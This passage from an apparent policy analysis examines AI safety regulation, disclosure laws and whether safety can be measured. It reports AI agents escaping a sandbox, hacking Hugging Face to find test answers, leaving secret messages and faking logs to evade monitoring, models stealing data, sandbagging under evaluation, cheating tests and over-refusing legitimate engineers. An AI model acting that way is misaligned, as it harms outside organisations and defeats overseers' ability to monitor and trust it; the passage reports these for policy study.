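Precise lists also encourage companies to complete every item and leave out worrying results that no item covers. The regulator could add a general duty to disclose anything else that would materially change a reader's view of the risk. Anthropic's test for redactions already comes close to this, because a public report that omitted such a result would leave readers with the wrong conclusion.

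### A clean audit of a weak plan

A procedural audit can make the more careful company look worse. Suppose two developers test their models on a simulated power company, and each model breaks in on five of ten attempts. The first developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model succeeds even once, and the second's requires them only after nine successes. Both release their models without the safeguards. The auditor fails the first developer and passes the second, although the models are equally dangerous. The first developer can avoid failing next year by raising its threshold to nine.

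Google can reply that procedural audits are useful even before standards exist. An ordinary audit firm could find out, without settling any scientific dispute, whether a company had skipped a test it promised to run or released a model before its safety team had finished. The work would also train auditors who could do substantive audits later. These are good reasons to start with procedural audits, but Google's plan sets no date for moving to substantive ones, and industry representatives would sit on the board of the body that adopts the standards.

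Anthropic's independent evaluator avoids much of the problem, because it would give its own view of the risk whatever the company's framework required. In the example, it could call both models dangerous. But another evaluator might disagree, and without a common standard it would be hard to tell which was right. ARI's proposal deals with the problem more directly, because a regulator that considered nine successes in ten far too many could set a lower federal maximum, and the second developer's framework would fail.

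Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which makes the question more urgent. There are no binding federal standards, so the auditors may have little to check developers against except the companies' own promises.

### Can the agency keep up?

ARI's solution depends on a regulator that can tell a good framework from a bad one. Schuett and colleagues assume that judging a company's safety measures is much easier than designing them. That seems right when a plan has an obvious flaw. An official who could not design a hacking test might still notice that a threshold was far too high, or that the developer had tested the model only with its safeguards on.

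A reassuring result is much harder to judge. If a developer reports that its model failed every hacking test, an official has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Developers employ more of the experts who could answer that question than the government does. ARI would give examiners direct access to the models, with dedicated funding and special authority to hire and pay specialists. Those provisions are at least as important as the standards, and Congress would have to keep funding them.

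The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan. A developer could go ahead whenever CAISI missed its deadline, so the mandatory evaluation would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Suppose CAISI had two teams that each took six weeks per evaluation, and five developers each released a new model every two months. CAISI could finish about 17 of the 30 evaluations needed each year. Under OpenAI's plan, the other 13 models could be released without a completed evaluation.

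If developers needed approval instead, those 13 models would have to wait, and the queue would grow every year. That would be safer in the short term, but it would put the agency under heavy pressure to approve models it had barely examined. Legislators would be choosing whether an understaffed agency means extra risk for the public or delay for developers and their customers.

OpenAI would avoid the backlog at first by making evaluations mandatory only after CAISI had enough staff and expertise. This is sensible, since a new duty would otherwise overwhelm the agency. But if Congress underfunded CAISI, it would postpone the duty indefinitely. ARI would have the government start examining developers immediately, which would give Congress a stronger reason to pay for the work.

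Even the reporting duties need a capable agency. The Institute for Security and Technology compares OpenAI's "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, the definition of an incident that companies had to report was still not settled.

### Candour and the power to block

A power to stop releases could make developers less honest in their reports. Under the fourth violation in Anthropic's list, a developer's own finding of significant risk could lead to a fine or a ban on new models. A company that writes a frank assessment would therefore be more likely to be penalized than one that describes the same evidence in softer language.

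Americans for Responsible Innovation promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. That reduces the risk of fines, but the government would still need the power to stop a dangerous model, and a delay can cost far more than a fine. If a new model would earn $300 million a month, a two-month halt would cost its developer $600 million in revenue.

Independent access to the models is a better protection. A developer gains little by softening its report if an evaluator will test the same model and publish a different conclusion. Anthropic also proposes fining companies for intentionally false or materially misleading statements about the required evaluations and disclosures, and wants civil penalties to grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

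Officials could also misuse the power, for example by delaying a company that had criticised the president. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues similarly think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration is doing. If they are right, rejecting a statutory power would leave officials with an informal one that has no published criteria.

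Anthropic suggests several safeguards, such as making the agency go to court, treating models of equal ability alike, and forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The last is the strictest, and would prevent some abuse but could also stop the government from using what it knows. OpenAI points out that the federal government has classified intelligence that no company can match. Suppose intelligence officers learned that a foreign group had found a way to use a new model against the power grid, and neither the developer nor its evaluator knew. Under Anthropic's strictest safeguard, the agency would have no grounds to act if the developer's paperwork was in order. Under ARI's 72-hour order, the agency could stop the model at once but would then have to show a judge the evidence.

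## Whether mandated reports inform anyone or change what companies do

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so nobody can say whether it has prevented an accident. There is some evidence on whether anyone has learned anything from the documents it requires, and whether developers have acted differently because they had to write them. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, which gave California's incident reports an early test. Researchers have studied older disclosure laws on pollution, drinking water, restaurants and hospitals for much longer, and their findings are mixed.

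### Frameworks before and after the law

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, before any American law required one. SB 53 therefore can't explain why the frameworks exist, though it could have made them more specific or harder to weaken.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are to be expected in such a young field, as the study acknowledges, but they still show how little the companies had committed to.

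Disclosure in general was getting worse. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers had changed the questions and the mix of companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how companies revised their frameworks, using 43 versions from twelve developers and every changelog or announcement that came with them. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a bad result. For each material change, he checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it.

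Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| This commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Something of this kind changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", is the sum of the last two rows. The 30% figure is safer to quote against the companies, because a careful reader can at least learn from a vague notice where to look.

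Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, failing to clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating", with doubling as an example, and later dropped the doubling figure.

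The 75% figure overstates the weakening because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework would be 48%. Counting changes can't settle whether the frameworks became weaker overall, since one lost threshold may matter more than several new procedures.

Revisions did not become clearer after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate of silence was 60% for the three revisions completed before January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Zhu thinks the law requires the wrong thing, because a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. He would require developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has already published marked-up copies for five of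 its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. This could be a breach of SB 53's duty to justify material changes. It depends on whether the document is the framework xAI uses to comply with SB 53, and on what "material" means in the statute, which doesn't define it.

The exact percentages in *Silent Revision* are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks on it, and Zhu was the only human coder. The models agreed closely on what had changed but less well on whether a company had announced it. When two other models recoded a sample of fifty commitments, the rate of unannounced changes moved by only a few percentage points, so the general pattern is probably right.

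### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with four releases. Its first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

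*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one couldn't. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range independence and relied on substitutes. If a company can wait until it releases a model to explain what its promise meant, it has a lot of freedom, even under a law that makes the promise binding.

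The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts models into risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models.

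This reply leaves a gap because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but that would not explain why its release reports, which must summarise such assessments, left the tiers out.

These complaints are good evidence that published reports can inform outsiders. A non-profit with no special access compared two sets of public documents and found a discrepancy that anyone could check. The non-profit could do little about the discrepancy, though, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. If each of the three later releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

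In February the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. By August it had announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). As of early December, no penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public.

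The dispute also supports critics who expect the law to produce paperwork. OpenAI told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. Zhu found that it had gone through four versions by July 2026 and that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them. If a company's staff don't use the framework that legally binds it, the law may have little effect on how they work.

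### What California has received

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He did not say whether any reports had arrived through the portal, or how many.

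The law had then been in force for seven months. A large developer on the default schedule should have sent at least two summaries of any internal-use assessments it had made. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the chair of the committee that examined the bill could not find out whether developers were complying, the confidential filings were not informing the Legislature, though they may have informed the emergency office.

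Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the portal, gives no count of filings. The office believes the best-known incident of 2026 was not reportable, so its first annual summary, due in January, could be nearly empty.

### The agents that got out

OpenAI had switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

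Several other cases came to light over the following weeks:

| Case | How the public learned of it | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a break-in, then OpenAI identified its own models | No, according to the state, though this is open to argument |
| Another OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub | OpenAI disclosed it | Probably not, since no injury is known |
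| Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems | Anthropic searched its old logs and disclosed what it found | No |
| Meta's AI got into an outside organisation's systems | Meta disclosed it | No |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it | No |

CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers a further batch that the company disclosed itself.

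These cases fell outside the law mainly because nobody was killed or injured, a limit that legislators chose. When the bill passed, San Francisco Public Press reported that hacking that caused no harm would not require a report.

The deception clause does not require harm, so it may still cover the Hugging Face case. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the exclusion covers this kind of test, but the Attorney General could reasonably argue that the clause applied. He would also have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially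 greater risk of catastrophe.

Snow gave the state's view on 10 August, before METR published its findings later that month. The office still defended the narrow definition in September, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and they will probably leave similar gaps because both are based heavily on California's text. Europe's Code of Practice comes closer to covering the break-in, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is injured. One of the models involved had already been released to the public, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the case was purely internal research. If the company did file a report, it went to the AI Office, not the public.

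The Anthropic cases show a different problem, late discovery. A contractor had left a test environment connected to the internet, and the company's models entered the three organisations' systems months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Even if California's law had covered these events, its 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered them. If a developer never searches its logs and so never discovers an incident, the period never starts.

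Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield both promote independent verifiers, and unsurprisingly see the incidents as an argument for such verifiers. They are right that no public body would have found these cases by itself. But victims and journalists also act as a check on companies, though an unreliable one. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems and announced it before OpenAI did, and Reuters uncovered the German case.

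Companies also controlled how much the public learned. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigate the break-in, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A state inspector would naturally ask about both. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, officials might also have learned of the May warning signs before July, though it's hard to know whether they would have understood them or acted.

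The clearest example of a report changing a company's conduct is OpenAI's disclosure, which was voluntary. After it, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found its three cases. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the Assembly hearing that the company had stopped running tests with open internet access while it built better monitoring. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

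The information here was most useful to a competitor, Anthropic, which had the same kind of tests and the same weakness. SB 53 would not have required the emergency office to warn Anthropic, so the episode is good evidence for Kolt and colleagues' proposal of a shared channel between developers. Ziosi and colleagues also say California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

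### Who reads the report, and what they can do

The best-known success of mandatory disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, American factories have had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures for each plant. Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995. James Hamilton (1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

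The 45% is a poor estimate of the inventory's effect, because factories across the country had to start reporting at once, which left no similar group for comparison, and because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) had a better comparison for drinking water. From the late 1990s, federal law required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations, but only those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

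Few people can switch to another water supplier, so competition was probably not the reason. Customers could complain to the supplier or to local politicians, and managers may have wanted to avoid mailing embarrassing news to thousands of homes.

Frontier AI reports lack such an obvious audience. People who drink bad water are the supplier's customers, but people who lose power in an attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Customers who read a risk report have little reason to pay more for a model that is less dangerous to strangers. Investors might care more, particularly now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, but they would need figures they could interpret. The emissions studies that the Ninth Circuit credited in the climate case concerned figures of that kind.

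### When the figures improve and safety doesn't

Restaurant hygiene grades should be close to an ideal form of disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest inspection, so customers could easily compare neighboring restaurants. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. For years, supporters of disclosure cited this finding as proof that disclosure worked.

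Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more and better data, and the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other southern Californian counties saw the same improvement without changing their grading.

People could easily make the same mistake with frontier AI. If developers report ten break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and two in 2027, someone will credit the reporting laws, when the companies may simply have disconnected their tests from the internet after the 2026 break-ins.

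New York began publishing hospital report cards on heart bypass surgery around 1990, giving death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. Using the state's data, Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which also published report cards, with similar patients in other states. They found that surgeons were operating on healthier people, that costs rose, and that outcomes got worse for the sickest patients, some of whom no longer got surgery that would have helped them.

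Adjusting for risk did not solve this, because doctors could see things about a patient that the formula left out. AI developers know even more about their tests than surgeons know about their patients. If regulators published a league table of test results, a developer could look for the version of each test that made its model seem least dangerous.

Companies can also improve the figures they report without lying. In Massachusetts, Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found water suppliers taking extra samples to avoid violating the rule on coliform bacteria. The rule allowed a large supplier up to 5% positive samples in a month. If 3 of its first 40 samples were positive, its rate was 7.5%, over the limit, but 20 more clean samples would bring the rate down to 5% without making the water cleaner. A developer could similarly improve a bad refusal rate by adding easy requests to the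 test.

The Toxics Release Inventory had similar problems. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount, and Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might reflect plants dropping below that threshold. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested that some companies had measured carelessly or made the numbers up.

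They could discover this only because someone else was measuring the air. The experiment in Gujarat likewise depended on a second team that returned to the same chimneys to measure them again. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be an outside evaluator who repeats the developer's tests on the same model. California does not require this, and the Illinois audits, though they will be useful, do not provide a second measurement.

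### Planning duties that wear off

Safety frameworks are plans as well as disclosures, and the best evidence on planning requirements also comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write plans for reducing pollution. Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. Plants that had to plan cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others, even though many of the laws did not require them to carry out their plans. The effect faded after about six years.

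The reason the effect faded is less certain. Managers who looked at their waste for the first time probably found cheap savings, and later reviews had less to find. If so, a required plan is most valuable to a company that has never made one, and the largest AI developers had all written frameworks before SB 53. But a frontier developer faces new dangers with each generation of models, whereas a paint factory may use the same chemicals for a decade. An annual review could keep finding problems at an AI developer if the staff who run the tests do it, rather than whoever maintains the compliance document.

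## Whether safety results can be measured before harm occurs

To enforce a rule that requires a safety result, a regulator would need some way to tell, before a catastrophe, whether a developer had achieved it. Supporters of outcome-based rules do not always explain how the regulator would do this. These rules appeal to them because the evidence on reports is mixed, and the regulator could look at the result instead of the paperwork.

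At least four things could count as the result:

| Possible result | Who could measure it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Courts, insurers, government statisticians | After the harm | Catastrophes are too rare to judge a developer by |
| Incidents and near misses | The developer, its victims, outside investigators | After something has gone wrong, usually on a small scale | The count depends on how hard people look |
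| Score on a dangerous-capability test, with safeguards on | The developer, a government body or a hired evaluator | Before release and after each update | The test may not resemble the real danger |
| Estimated probability of catastrophe | Risk analysts or panels of forecasters | At any time | Nobody can check the number |

The public cares about harm, and the other three are substitutes for it. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the legal scholar Coglianese (2017) points out that performance rules differ in how close the required outcome is to the regulator's real goal. He warns that these rules can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

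### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Suppose a developer has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of it going n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n years without a catastrophe, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n.

A regulator would therefore need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 a year. With five large developers, that would take 600 years, or 6,000 years if the limit were 1 in 10,000.

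The record so far is much smaller. If five developers had each run frontier models for four years without a catastrophe, those 20 developer-years would rule out only yearly risks above about 14%. Even this overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the risk stays constant. A 2023 model could not have broken into a well-defended company, so its lack of catastrophes is hardly evidence about a model that can.

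Clean records also do little to distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. A developer with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. One that is ten times as dangerous has a 90% chance. A regulator that waited for a catastrophe before acting would probably treat the two alike for the whole decade.

Liability avoids part of this problem because a court has to decide only who caused one accident, not how often such accidents happen. But a regulator deciding in advance whether to approve a model cannot judge it by the harm it causes.

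### Counting near misses

Near misses happen more often than actual harm, so regulators can learn from them sooner. If agents escaped from a developer's control about once in every ten developer-years, 30 developer-years without an escape would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. Five developers would reach that total in six years.

Small counts are still noisy. Suppose the industry had ten serious escapes one year and five the next. If the escapes were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, the 15 escapes would be split at least that favourably between the two years about 15% of the time. An official who announced that the rules had halved the danger could easily be wrong.

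It is also unclear how near misses relate to catastrophes. Aviation investigators have learned from many decades of crashes which small failures lead to large ones. Nobody has comparable data for AI, and an agent that posts to a website without permission may have little in common with one that could black out a city.

In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), an article for Knowledge at Wharton, Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Standard definitions would let officials compare one developer's incidents with another's, and verification would make it harder for a company to leave out embarrassing ones. For common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, a system like this could eventually support outcome-based rules. It could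 not do so for catastrophes, because until one happens, the only evidence about it in even a perfect record of harm would come from smaller, similar incidents.

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer writing as prof serious (2026) worries that rules based on speculative harms entrench assumptions and protect incumbents. The engineer would prefer governments to invest in detecting emerging harms and intervening quickly. This advice has the same limit, since it is sensible only for harms that start small and leave time to react. But the engineer also accepts preventing failures that have a credible technical basis, and it has become hard to deny that AI hacking has such a basis.

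### What hacking tests can measure

Evaluators can measure hacking ability better than they can measure most other dangers, because they can build a fairly realistic company network and everyone can agree on whether the attacker got in. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called Zero Energy and reported in its December 2026 results that two OpenAI models had defeated it.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a fictional company with separate systems for its offices, its administrators and its researchers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The models started with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems. AISI told them only their objective, which was to take administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. They designed experiments to test their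 hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in the headline presumably refers to a faster run. The median for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429.

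Twelve runs are enough to show that a model usually succeeds. If the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Showing that a model almost never succeeds takes far more runs. AISI would have needed about 3,000 failures in a row to say with the same confidence that a model succeeded less than once in 1,000 attempts.

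At $168 a run, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, which any frontier developer could afford. But all of them would test the model against the same network, and a model that always failed there might succeed against a company with different software. Tests can therefore show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. A rule requiring stronger safeguards once a model had passed a hacking test would be fairly practical, but a rule requiring proof that the model could not hack would be much harder to enforce.

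A success in the test also does not translate directly into risk. The models' safeguards were off, so the result cannot serve as the score in the table above. No security staff were watching the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in setting up a router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks. But a bigger budget, better tools or a human steering the model could have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

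A second evaluator found a similar jump in ability between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed every attempt on Zero Energy. On a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, the success rates were:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
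| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both evaluators agree about which model is better at hacking. But they would give a legislator very different pass marks, because GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy and never solved an Elite challenge. Sol also did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so human difficulty labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. If a statute banned models that could solve "hard" hacking problems, whether a model was banned might depend on who wrote the problems.

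The tests also go out of date quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulation of a weakly defended company network. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Eight months later, newer models were beating a much harder network every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". A legislature would probably be even worse than these test designers at predicting how long a test will last.

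### Where test scores mislead

The effort an evaluator puts into a test can change the result, a problem that researchers call elicitation. AISI tracks how quickly models are improving by the length of the hacking tasks they can finish. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. For the February estimate, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the lower limit, that run would very likely have used up its tokens before it got in and been scored as a failure.

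AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast the field appears to move. A developer that wanted a reassuring score could stop the test early. The law could set a minimum budget, but someone would have to keep raising it.

Models can also recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that in experiments some models have deliberately done worse when they were being evaluated. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and took precautions to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research. An agent that can infer this much can probably also tell when it is being tested.

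Some errors can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer instead of working it out, as OpenAI's agents tried to do at Hugging Face, may get credit for a skill it lacks. Evaluators therefore have to read through what the model did, which takes much longer than recording a score.

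No test covers everything, and the omissions can be serious. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past a model's safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another experiment, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

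American regulators made a similar mistake with air bags. They first required crash tests only with dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), in which Coglianese summarises his research, calls this tunnel vision. Regulators were able to correct the test by examining the accidents and adding dummies of other sizes, but nobody wants to rely on learning from a pandemic in the same way.

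His other example is child-resistant packaging. The early containers were so hard to open that frustrated adults left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A refusal test for AI could backfire similarly. A model could raise its score and pass by refusing every question about industrial controllers, including those from a power company's own engineers trying to fix a flaw. That might make the company easier to attack.

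Once a score decides whether a company can sell its product, the company has a strong reason to train for the test. If the law used a fixed list of 1,000 attack requests, a developer could teach its model to refuse those and little else. Keeping the requests secret and replacing them often would help, but a well-funded body would have to write the new ones. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) goes further and proposes that officials govern "through inquiry", arguing that benchmarks miss how models perform for the test. An investigator who can follow up a suspicious result is harder to fool than a fixed list. But approval would then depend on the investigator's judgement, and the rule would lose much of the certainty that made a numerical result attractive.

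Testing for danger can itself be dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI's agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October, AISI published an examination of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on people through software they rely on. A law that required every developer to run such tests would also need rules for containing the tests.

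### Methods that nobody has agreed on

Safety results are easier to measure for hacking than for other risks. In its review of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the plan's most important duties rely on methods that do not yet exist. It says there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, recursive self-improvement (in which AI speeds up the development of its successors), cyberattacks, or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI proposes that the federal testing body develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

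The review's main concern is that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the tests might take years to develop. In the meantime, the old duties would be gone and nobody could enforce the new ones. The think tank believes Congress could put the disclosure part of the plan into effect soonest, because the state laws and the companies' own documents already provide templates.

Methods exist, although none has been agreed on, and the June review is probably too pessimistic about measuring hacking risks, given the December results. There are also early measures for loss of control. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. A regulator could use that as a warning, but it would be rash to use it as an estimate of how often the model would do the same outside a simulation, because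 the model may detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

Coglianese and Lazer's test is whether government can measure the output cheaply. By that test, legislators could set a limit on AI models' hacking ability years before they could sensibly set one on loss of control.

Estimating the probability of catastrophe would remove the need for a separate test for each danger, but Bengio and colleagues say computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviour. Even engineers with far better data have struggled to estimate such risks. In 1975 a study for the American nuclear regulator put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted four years later, when American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The study's estimate implied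 about a 2.5% chance of a melt in that time. The engineers may have been unlucky, but they more likely underestimated the risk.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) explain why very small risk estimates deserve suspicion. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1), a thousand times the calculated figure. A developer could therefore meet almost any numerical limit on paper without anyone having much reason to trust the estimate.

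### Arguing that a model is safe

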